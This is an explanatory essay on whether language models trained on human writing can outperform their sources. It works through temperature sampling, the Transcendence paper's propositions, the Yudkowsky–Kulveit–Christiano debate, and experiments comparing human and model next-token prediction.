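# Why a language model may outperform the people whose writing it learned from

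## What would it mean for a language model to outperform the people it learned from?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and adjust it until those probabilities fit what the writers wrote. Many people conclude that such a model can at best equal the people whose writing it learned from, because it has nothing else to learn from and training only makes it resemble them more. Others argue that predicting human text can, by itself, produce better answers than the writers gave.

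*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that was online by March 2023, reconstructs the argument behind the pessimistic view. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, and N stands for any future member.) According to this argument, a language model only needs to model people well to predict what they write. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears nowhere in the training text, and a model gains nothing in training from being able to produce it. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician can find. The post rejects this argument because text also records things its writers could not have produced unaided, such as games between chess engines, so predicting text can be harder than writing it. Still, it is natural to expect a ceiling. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from that expectation, since a perfect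 match looks like the best possible result if the only objective is to match what people do.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each word in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is one token, the model takes the first five words and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. This computation, which runs from the input through a fixed number of layers to the probabilities, is called a forward pass. Each further token requires another forward pass, with the earlier tokens included in the input.

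Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the people who write this sentence end it with "Canberra", 25% with "Sydney" and 5% with "Melbourne". Training computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.25, its loss is 0.36 when the text continues with "Canberra" and 1.39 when it continues with "Sydney".

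Averaged over all the texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies, and here that minimum is about 0.75. A model that gave "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02 would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be higher, about 0.90. Training on this loss therefore favours matching the writers, including their errors.

A model with no training beyond this is a base model. To get text out of it, a program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the network again. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the chance of "Canberra" rises from 70% to about 88%, and at 0.2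 it passes 99%. At 2 it falls to about 54%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely answer every time. *Aside Let's Bisect an LLM* (2025), a blog post, reports a test of this on a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. At temperature zero, two different seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) gave the same output.

None of this changes the network. The base model that answers "Sydney" a quarter of the time at temperature 1 almost never does at a temperature near 0, so any claim about a model's performance has to include how its answers were sampled.

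### Better than whom?

A model can predict the next token, the task it was trained on, better than people do without giving better answers to questions than they do. For example, someone who is bad at guessing the next word of a stranger's letter may still know the capital of Australia.

When the comparison is about answers, whether a model outperforms people depends on whom it has to beat. Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) distinguishes four standards, given here in slightly tidied notation. Write $a$ for the correct answer to a question and $\hat a_i$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $n$. The model meets a standard if its expected squared error, over some set of questions, is no larger than the quantity in the last column.

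| Standard | The model must do at least as well as | Error to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | people on average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | the average of people's answers | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | whoever is best on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

Breadth matters in the gap between the strong and super-strong standards. A hydrologist might answer 90% of questions about water correctly and 50% of questions about insects, while an entomologist has the reverse record. On a test with equal numbers of each, both would score 70%. A model that gets 85% on both subjects would beat each of them by fifteen points overall but lose to each in their own field. One commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* calls it a trivial point that a system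 as good as every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any particular human. The logic is trivial, but the added capability could be important to the system's users.

The super-strong standard is harder to meet than it looks because it selects the best person for each question after the answer is known. If a thousand people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one would almost certainly be right. But a model that met this standard would not necessarily outperform all people together. If one surveyor overestimates a mountain's height by 100 metres and another underestimates it by 100 metres, their average is exactly right, while the better individual estimate is still 100 metres off. People also argue, check one another's work and divide up problems, which none of the four formulas captures.

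Some of the disagreement about ceilings arises because people switch between these meanings. Another commenter under the same post considers it technically false that a future GPT "cannot exceed human capacity", but suspects that people who claim this are really arguing that scaling up GPT-3 will not lead to artificial general intelligence. The commenter does expect some limits on a model that only learns to predict text. Someone can hold that position and still accept that the model beats its best source at chess or trivia.

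### The formal definition

Zhang and colleagues take the best single source as the one to beat. They call the sources experts, however weak they are, and describe each of the $k$ experts by a function $f_i(y|x)$, the probability that expert $i$ gives output $y$ to input $x$. For each training input, an expert chosen uniformly at random supplies the output. The data therefore follow the average of the experts' distributions,

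$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each output. The quality of any predictor $f$ is its expected reward when inputs come from a test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$ and outputs from $f$ itself:

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)].$$

Let $\hat f$ be the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the data. Transcendence, their word for outperforming the sources, is the case where

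$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i).$$

In words: on the test, the model's expected reward exceeds that of its best source.

In the sentence about Australia, one writer puts "Canberra" 80% of the time and another 60%. The reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else, so the writers score 0.8 and 0.6. The model that minimizes the loss reproduces the average of their distributions and scores 0.7, which is below the better writer's 0.8. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so faithful copying never meets the definition in this set-up, and to that extent the common view is correct. If the same model samples its answers at a temperature near zero, however, it scores almost 1.

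Whether a model outperforms its sources depends as much on the test as on the temperature. The definition compares the model's average score over the whole test with each source's average separately, so the 85% model above would count as outperforming both scientists. Without the questions about insects, it would score lower than the hydrologist.

The reward, too, must not depend on the sources' own opinions. Cunningham points out that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so a model that surpassed the labellers would be marked wrong where it correctly disagreed with them. For image recognition, he suggests taking new photographs of dogs or blurring old ones, so that the tester knows what is in the picture without relying on what people see in it. Some tasks have no such solution. If a sentence means what readers generally take it to mean, no model can understand it better than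 readers generally do. In chess, the rules determine who won, which is one reason the clearest results come from there.

Zhang and colleagues also idealize the learner by assuming that it has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it fits $\bar f$ exactly. These assumptions simplify the proofs, but they exclude any effects of how a real network computes and learns, and two of the main arguments for outperformance depend on those effects.

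### Three reasons and five mechanisms

A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* states three reasons why a model might go beyond its training data:

1. Individual people make random errors, and also systematic ones because each is aware of only part of the relevant information, so the most likely continuation of a text may be the best one even though no person produces it consistently.
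2. People may think for a very long time while writing, whereas the model has to predict each token with a relatively small, fixed amount of computation.
3. The model's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data, may differ from people's, so it may fail to pick up human behaviour that comes from human biases and has no other connection with reality.

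The commenter offers these as possibilities and cites as evidence Maia, a family of chess programs trained to imitate human players. Its developers do report in Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the rating range of the games it learned from.

Unlike the other two arguments, the argument from computation has a gap. Having less time than the writer seems like a handicap. It becomes an advantage only if training under that constraint produces fast methods that the model can then use more often, or for longer, than a person could.

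Cunningham instead derived five mechanisms from a simple model in which people observe parts of the world and a computer learns to predict their answers. He calls the first mechanism noise. People answer the same question differently from one another and from one day to the next, and a computer that always gives the average answer avoids that variation. This matches the part of the comment's first reason that concerns random error.

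Specialization and interpolation correspond, more loosely, to the half about partial information. Under specialization, people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about water will answer like a hydrologist. For the same reason, it will answer a question about astrology like an astrologer. The model picks out the relevant writers from the wording of the question, so no errors need to cancel. Under interpolation, the model combines what different people wrote and can answer a question that none of them could. Cunningham's example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, though he knew of no confirmed case. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization in experiments with simulated experts.

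The mechanism Cunningham calls priors is close to the argument from inductive bias, but the comment is about human mistakes that a network fails to absorb, whereas Cunningham has in mind regularities in the data that people missed. For example, a model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. He adds that this gain could stay hidden, because a model asked directly where Venus will be on a given date may answer as an astronomer would. It might give the better prediction if prompted with the opening words of an observation report for that date. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

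The remaining item, tacit knowledge, has no counterpart in the comment. People can often recognize a persuasive paragraph or a good picture without being able to make one. A model that accurately predicts their judgements contains that knowledge in usable form. A search procedure can then look for the paragraph that the model rates highest, which is a step beyond prediction. Conversely, the argument from computation has no counterpart in Cunningham's list, because his people and computers differ in their observations and assumptions, but not in how long they spend on a problem.

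### Setting later training aside

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers written by paid workers. Cunningham still counts this as imitation, but of a narrower group, and he suspects that the model loses some of what specialists know. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the model learns to produce what people approve of instead of imitating what they write. Cunningham cites an experiment in which raters preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time, but he cautions that the human summarizers may not have been working to the raters' criteria. When a game or a test supplies the score, reinforcement learning can work without human judgement, as when a program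 learns Go by playing against itself.

Discussions of whether human performance limits language models often don't separate text prediction from reinforcement learning. In a 2023 paper that Cunningham identifies as one of the few to address the question, Samuel Bowman gave two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound: models train on far more data than any person sees, and many then receive reinforcement learning. Only the first reason concerns prediction. Levoso, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, adds that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how developers build current models, so it is less safe to attribute their abilities mainly to text prediction.

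Zhang and colleagues assume that a model's specialized knowledge and capacities already come from the cross-entropy loss, so they leave later training outside their scope. A high score from a current assistant cannot test this assumption, because the score also reflects later training. Cleaner evidence comes from base models and from small models that researchers train from scratch on sources whose skill they have measured.

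## Does predicting human text require only human ability?

The argument that a language model can't outperform the people whose writing it learned from assumes that predicting what a person writes takes no more ability than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) disputes this assumption with examples of text that is easy to write but hard to predict. Other researchers raised objections to the post.

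Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever compiles it can pick 101 and 113, multiply them, and write "11413, 101, 113". A model that predicts this line from left to right gets 11413 first, and it can give "101" a high probability only if it can factor the number. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still trivial, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to do it.

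He makes the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short string of characters. They are easy to run, but the ones cryptographers use are practically impossible to reverse. Someone can therefore easily write a page that gives the hash before the original text, but a model has no practical way to predict that text from the hash. *Implications of Predicting the Next Token*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, places such pages at the hard end of a range that begins with a teenager repeating one word over and over. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, falls between the two because a short procedure can decode it. Web pages that print a Base64 string followed by the decoded text give a model practice at decoding, although no developer designed that exercise.

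All these examples depend on the order of the text. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, argues that if texts always described causes before effects, a predictor would be no better than the process it predicted. But writers often give the outcome first. A chess report may name the winner before the moves, and Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor, given the information that White wins, could play White's side better than any person.

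### Facts that the writer only had to copy

Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples, such as news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. Researchers who report that their treated mice lived 14% longer got that figure from their data. A model has only the introduction and methods from which to predict it, so predicting it accurately would require estimating how the experiment was likely to turn out.

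*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. Imagine a model that has read only texts from before 1601 and has to predict Brahe's journal. The better it could work out where Mars would be, and when the planet would seem to reverse direction, the lower its loss would be, even though Brahe couldn't have worked this out himself. However, a note on the same page says that language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, which weakens the example. Training rewards accurate positions, and a network may get those from regularities in the data without learning the law.

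*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* mentions chess-engine games, in which no person chose the moves. Someone can paste in a game between two copies of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, without any skill at chess, but a model would have to play at Stockfish's level to reach the lowest possible loss on that page. The post claims only that human authorship of the web doesn't rule out this level of play, and it leaves open whether any real network could learn it. Program output is common online, and *Implications of Predicting the Next Token* observes that language models continue text from Python interpreters and Unix shells reasonably well.

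The chess engine is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can outperform its sources. If the training data include Stockfish's games, then Stockfish is one of the sources, and a model that matched it would beat every human player without beating its best source. Mars is a better example because nobody in the imagined training text, including Brahe, who only observed the planet, could forecast its position correctly.

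### Predicting a mistake and making one

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher who recognizes the habit can predict the 45 and still know that the answer is 35. Yudkowsky argues that GPTs are in the teacher's position, because they are trained to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. He compares a good predictor to an actress who can reproduce all of a character's errors without being as error-prone as he is.

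Yudkowsky's most extreme case is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind that hears the first three and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. The speaker can say whatever comes to mind, but the predictor would need extraordinarily detailed knowledge of the speaker. Yudkowsky adds that people spend hours writing some of the texts that a model has to predict immediately.

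Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who criticized the post the next day, thinks this picture is unrealistic for any system with limited resources. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to follow the same faulty procedure. Random errors are unpredictable, so a network would waste capacity by trying to predict them. On this account, a network that predicts 45 might contain the pupil's procedure without anything like the teacher's understanding.

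But the network must contain more than the faulty procedure, because other pupils in the training text write 35. To have a low loss on all of them, a model needs both procedures and a way to tell from the context which pupil is writing. The model therefore needs more than either pupil does, though less than the teacher knows.

### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human. Kulveit agrees that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but he disagrees that the task is harder than being human. He says human brains also make predictions, and part of their work is to minimize errors in predicting what the senses will deliver. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory behind this, predictive coding, which holds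 that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sense data and adjusting its connections. Predicting sense data perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since it would amount to understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. Neither people nor GPTs predict perfectly. What a system learns depends on how it uses limited computation, and we can infer little about that from the lowest possible loss. Similarly, we can't infer how clever people are from the fact that they would gain from predicting lottery numbers and that some try.

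The sentence also compares a task with an ability. Being human has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well the human has to perform. In a later exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit suggested fixing this by specifying a level of performance for each task. Predicting the activity of the retina well enough to live as a typical person is then clearly easier than predicting the next word almost perfectly. He found this comparison uninformative because no model predicts almost perfectly.

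Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses an analogy to argue that the difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't show how capable a model is. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so the game is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet someone who plays at random wins a third of the time, and we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano thinks reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

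One reply in the same exchange is that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need perfect prediction. He was answering people who say that training on human text gives a model no reason to become better than humans, and to refute them it is enough that the loss keeps falling as a model improves beyond the human level. Yudkowsky affirmed a similarly modest reading, that the task is harder than matching human performance at it. That is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Kulveit answered that he had never denied the broad claim, only the reasoning behind it.

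The modest claim seems right, and it removes the argument for a ceiling at human ability, but it doesn't establish how far a network will get. Training changes the network in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. A network can gradually learn to forecast Mars's position because each slightly better forecast lowers the loss slightly. It can't learn to reverse a cryptographic hash this way, because a slightly better attempt doesn't lower the loss at all, so the lower loss it would get from succeeding has practically no effect on training.

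Learning to use distant context in ordinary prose does seem to bring gradual rewards. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four open models predicted web text as the amount of preceding text grew. The loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had inferred from experiments with people that the benefit levelled off at around 100 characters. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly than its predictions from short ones.

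### People against models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) rejected an earlier estimate that people predict text better than GPT-3. The estimate, in circulation in 2020, gave people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A predictor that always spread its probability evenly over 12 tokens would have a perplexity of 12. The paper traced the human figure to a study that had asked people to rate how human various sentences seemed, then extrapolated far beyond the models it had tested. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues ran two experiments of their own to test whether models had already passed the human level.

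In one experiment, 60 people read random passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and repeatedly guessed the single most likely next token before seeing the right one. They were staff or advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

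Many tokens are fragments of words, which are awkward for people to predict. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models may be better at predicting. They cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on a podcast transcript, in which 50 people pooled together got 28% right and GPT-2 got 36%. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports that a small GPT-2, adapted to predict whole words, was about as accurate as people on a first reading. The model pulled far ahead only when the passage was repeated, because it recalled the text almost perfectly.

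Accuracy on the best guess ignores the other probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates, the real next token $y$ and a token $x$ that GPT-2 small had generated, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99% for which was real. Each answer implies a ratio $r(x,y|c)$ between the probabilities of $x$ and $y$ in context $c$. If $h$ is the person's distribution and $g$ that of GPT-2 small, then

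$$h(y|c)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x|c)}{h(y|c)}\right)^{-1}\approx\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_j,y|c)}{g(x_j|c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The sum on the left runs over the whole vocabulary, while the one on the right needs only $n$ sampled tokens, because dividing by $g$ corrects for how often GPT-2 small generates each of them. A scoring rule gave players a reason to report their own ratio and ignore what they suspected about how the computer had chosen the alternative.

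The resulting estimate put people behind GPT-2 small, but it is rough. It rests on 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages and treats all participants as if they shared one distribution. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and badly calibrated confidence carries a severe penalty, so people may have scored worse partly because they had trouble stating probabilities. However, the method tends to underestimate any predictor's loss, which makes people look better than they are. Shlegeris and colleagues consider the estimate reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but don't claim a precise value.

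The newest comparison uses a game that Shannon introduced in 1951, in which people guess the next letter until they get it right. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, had 184 volunteers play it on sentences from Ukrainian news articles, and tested base models on sentences from the same articles, all published after the models' training data ended. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that players got at the $i$-th attempt, Shannon's method gives the bounds

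$$\sum_i q_i\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i .$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the language, its unpredictability in bits per character. The loss the players could have achieved by attaching well-calibrated probabilities to their guesses also lies between these bounds. The lower bound holds because a player's $i$-th choice cannot have a probability above $1/i$.

The human bounds were 0.599 and 1.201 bits per character. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, scored 0.980 in its smallest version and 0.717 in its largest. Lavreniuk and colleagues conclude that the models predict better. Their results support this conclusion but don't prove it, because every Gemma score lies between the two human bounds. The upper bound also depends heavily on which sessions are counted. It is 1.201 with the worst 65% of sessions removed, 1.830 with none removed and 0.896 with 80% removed. The models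 could also use punctuation, which the players could not.

Reading times provide indirect evidence that newer models predict text better than people do. People read predictable words faster, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship has since reversed, because newer models predict words that readers do not. They attribute the difference to memory. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A reader who has never learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo can't be expected to predict the town's name. A model can also retrieve the exact words of a passage many pages back.

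Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary, since most of the reading studies didn't vary memory in a controlled way. If the memory explanation is right, much of the models' lead comes from remembering more text, which is less impressive than the inferences about experiments and planets in Yudkowsky's examples. Memory may also explain a result in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), where ChatGPT predicted the meaning of eight story clauses that none of six or seven people predicted. The researchers suspect it had memorized some of the stories.

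### A perfect predictor still writes human mistakes

A model that predicts text much better than people may still not write better than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, although GPT-2 beats them at prediction. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and spend capacity on details that no reader cares about. Ward A, another commenter under Yudkowsky's post, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People want to know whether the model can supply "Kenya", but predicting "rainy" matters just as much to the loss.

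Better prediction does not close this gap by itself. At temperature 1, even a perfect predictor repeats people's mistakes as often as they make them, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Context can make mistakes more frequent. If the earlier lines of a worksheet come from the pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, a perfect predictor answers 52 − 17 with 45 almost every time. A weaker predictor that had not detected the habit might have written the correct answer, 35.

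On the "simulators" view, named after an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, a base model has learned how many kinds of text develop. It infers from the context what kind of text it has been given and continues it. *Implications of Predicting the Next Token*, which defends this view, describes a player of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, who could "call for the chopper" in any story and have a Vietnam-era helicopter rescue him. The phrase made the text look like a war story, so the model continued it as one. Similarly, a worksheet full of subtraction errors leads the model to produce more of them, even if it could compute the correct answers.

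*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by rejecting the simulators view, but one commenter objects that Yudkowsky's argument establishes only that the training task is prediction, not how the network accomplishes it. Christiano asks whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what a person would say, or the human reasoning it predicts. For example, someone could ask a model directly how a news story will end, or have it predict a person reasoning about the ending step by step. Christiano thinks the direct answer benefits from tacit knowledge that people lack, while the imitated reasoning works for the same reasons it works for people. He expected the balance between the two to remain an empirical question for some time.

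Real models are not perfect predictors. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) found that GPT-2, BLOOM (an open multilingual model) and ChatGPT matched the variety of people's next-word choices fairly poorly. The models may therefore make mistakes at a different rate than people do, but the poor match is no reason to expect a lower rate.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes estimating how likely each continuation is from giving the best answer. Training on text rewards accurate estimates. To give better answers than the writers did, a model has to leave out of its output mistakes that its training rewarded it for predicting.

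## How can a model be more accurate than writers who make random mistakes?

Suppose a bookkeeper adds up the same long column of figures on ten different days. She gets the right total on seven days and a different wrong total on each of the other three. Her answers vary like those of a language model at a temperature above zero, where the most likely answer doesn't come up every time. Anyone who saw all ten totals could be more accurate than she is by reporting the most frequent one, even if they couldn't add.

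Giving the same answer every time avoids the variation that Cunningham calls noise, but this helps only if that answer is better than the varying answers it replaces. Zhang and colleagues worked out conditions under which it is better.

### Copying the average is not enough

Their first result, Proposition 1, is that a model that fits the data perfectly and samples at temperature 1 never outperforms its best source. This generalizes the example with two writers and Canberra. As before, $\bar f$ is the average of the distributions of $k$ equally likely sources.

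The proof starts with training. For each input, the expected cross-entropy loss of a model $f$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar f, f) = H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f).$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the sources' answers, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the sources' frequencies and is zero only when the two agree. With unlimited data, the learner therefore ends up with $\hat f = \bar f$.

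The rest follows from how the reward works. A predictor's expected reward is a sum in which each answer's reward counts in proportion to the answer's probability. The reward of an average of distributions is therefore the average of their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The two sides are equal only if all the sources are equally good.

The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question. If people specialize instead, a model might outperform every source even at temperature 1, though removing random mistakes still requires a lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues leave specialization to future work.

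### What a lower temperature changes

At a temperature below 1, the model's output no longer follows the sources' average. Let $\hat f_{\max}$ be the predictor that always gives the model's most likely answer. By Proposition 2, there is a temperature below 1 at which the model outperforms all its sources, and continues to do so at every lower temperature, if and only if $\hat f_{\max}$ has a higher expected reward than the best source. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's expected reward approaches that of $\hat f_{\max}$, so if $\hat f_{\max}$ outperforms the best source, the model does too at a low enough temperature.

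Proposition 3 applies this to a single source, like the bookkeeper. Suppose someone picks an answer at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gives the right one. On a question with four options and $\rho = 0.4$, she gives the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The right answer is her most likely answer, so a model trained only on her answers gets every question right at a temperature near zero.

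This result holds for any $\rho$ below 1, but it relies heavily on the assumption of unlimited data. If she guesses 99% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 25.75% and each wrong one 24.75%. The proposition still implies a perfect score, but an observer would need about 20,000 of her answers to the same question before the gap between the right answer and a given wrong one reached twice its standard error.

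When a model learns from several sources, choosing the most likely answer works like a vote. Zhang and colleagues call it an implicit majority vote, although the winner needs only more probability than any other answer, and each source can split its vote. Suppose one writer gives the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise says "P", while another gives it 40% of the time and otherwise says "Q". Each writer's most common answer is wrong, but when the two writers are averaged, the right answer has 40% and the wrong ones have 30% each. A model that samples from this average at a temperature near zero is right every time, even though the right answer would get no votes if each writer voted only for their most common answer.

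The standard temperature rule, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, shows how quickly the vote takes effect. Take two possible answers, with the right one at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the right answer's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.69,$$

and at 0.1 it becomes 0.98. If the right answer starts at 0.4 instead, the same rule reduces it to 0.31 and then to 0.02. Temperature strengthens whichever answer is ahead, and nothing in the rule depends on whether that answer is true.

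A test usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a writer has a 0.7 chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 30%. The model would then score as follows.

| Temperature | Questions most answers get right | Questions most answers get wrong | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
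| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 69% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Choosing the most likely answer raises overall accuracy by twelve points, but it lowers accuracy from 30% to zero on the second kind of question, where most answers are wrong. With enough questions of that kind, the loss would outweigh the gain. If they made up 60% of the total, sampling at temperature 1 would score 46%, and choosing the most likely answer would score only 40%.

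Whether the model's 70% beats the best writer depends on why the writers' answers differ. If all the writers are alike but inconsistent, each would score 58% on average, and the model beats them all. But the 0.7 could also arise because seven writers in ten know the answer and always give it. Then one well-informed writer might know nearly all the answers and score 95%. The frequencies don't distinguish the two cases, because the training data could contain the same answers in the same proportions in both.

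Zhang and colleagues print a temperature formula that divides the probabilities by the temperature before exponentiating, whereas the standard formula divides their logarithms. Under their formula, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.55 at a temperature of 1, which would leave it unchanged under the standard formula. Both formulas put all the probability on the most likely answer as the temperature approaches zero, and the proof of Proposition 2 needs only that limit.

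### Older evidence from people

The idea that a combined answer can beat the people behind it is much older than language models. For numerical answers, it rests on an identity. If $a$ is the truth, $\hat a_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $\bar a$ is the average of $n$ answers, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat a_i-a)^2 = (\bar a-a)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

People's average squared error equals the squared error of their average answer, which includes any mistakes they share, plus the variance of their answers. Averaging the answers removes the variance and leaves only the error of the average. So the average answer can't do worse than people do on average, but it may still do worse than the best of them.

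*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a LessWrong post, applies the best-known example of the wisdom of the crowd to language models. Visitors to a fair in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% off the actual weight of 1,198 pounds. The post concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd, not that of its individual members.

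The post attributes all of the guessers' error to random noise, on the grounds that they knew about oxen. One commenter disputed this, pointing out that if every guesser had been unbiased, Galton could have asked one person many times instead of asking a crowd. A crowd is useful because it can also cancel out the biases of people who consistently guess too high or too low, provided that these biases differ. Another commenter accepted the argument for noise but saw no reason why bias couldn't account for most of the error.

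The post also treats any difference in likelihood between the writer's word and the most likely word as noise, but a commenter replied that it might sometimes be creativity. An unusual word after "the capital of Australia is" is almost always a mistake, but in a poem it may be the best word in the line. The argument from random error is therefore strongest for questions with a right answer. It doesn't even suit some practical decisions. One reply mentions a venture capital firm whose policy was to reject any company that all its partners wanted to invest in.

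For answers that can't be averaged, the corresponding result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If $n$ people, with $n$ odd, vote independently between two answers and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If each juror is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority of a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a jury of 101 about 98%. If $p = 0.4$, these fall to 25% and 2%. A model that matches its sources' frequencies exactly and gives the most likely answer behaves like an infinitely large jury, so it is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. Independence matters as much as $p$. If all 101 jurors had read the same mistaken encyclopaedia entry, their majority would be no more accurate than a single juror.

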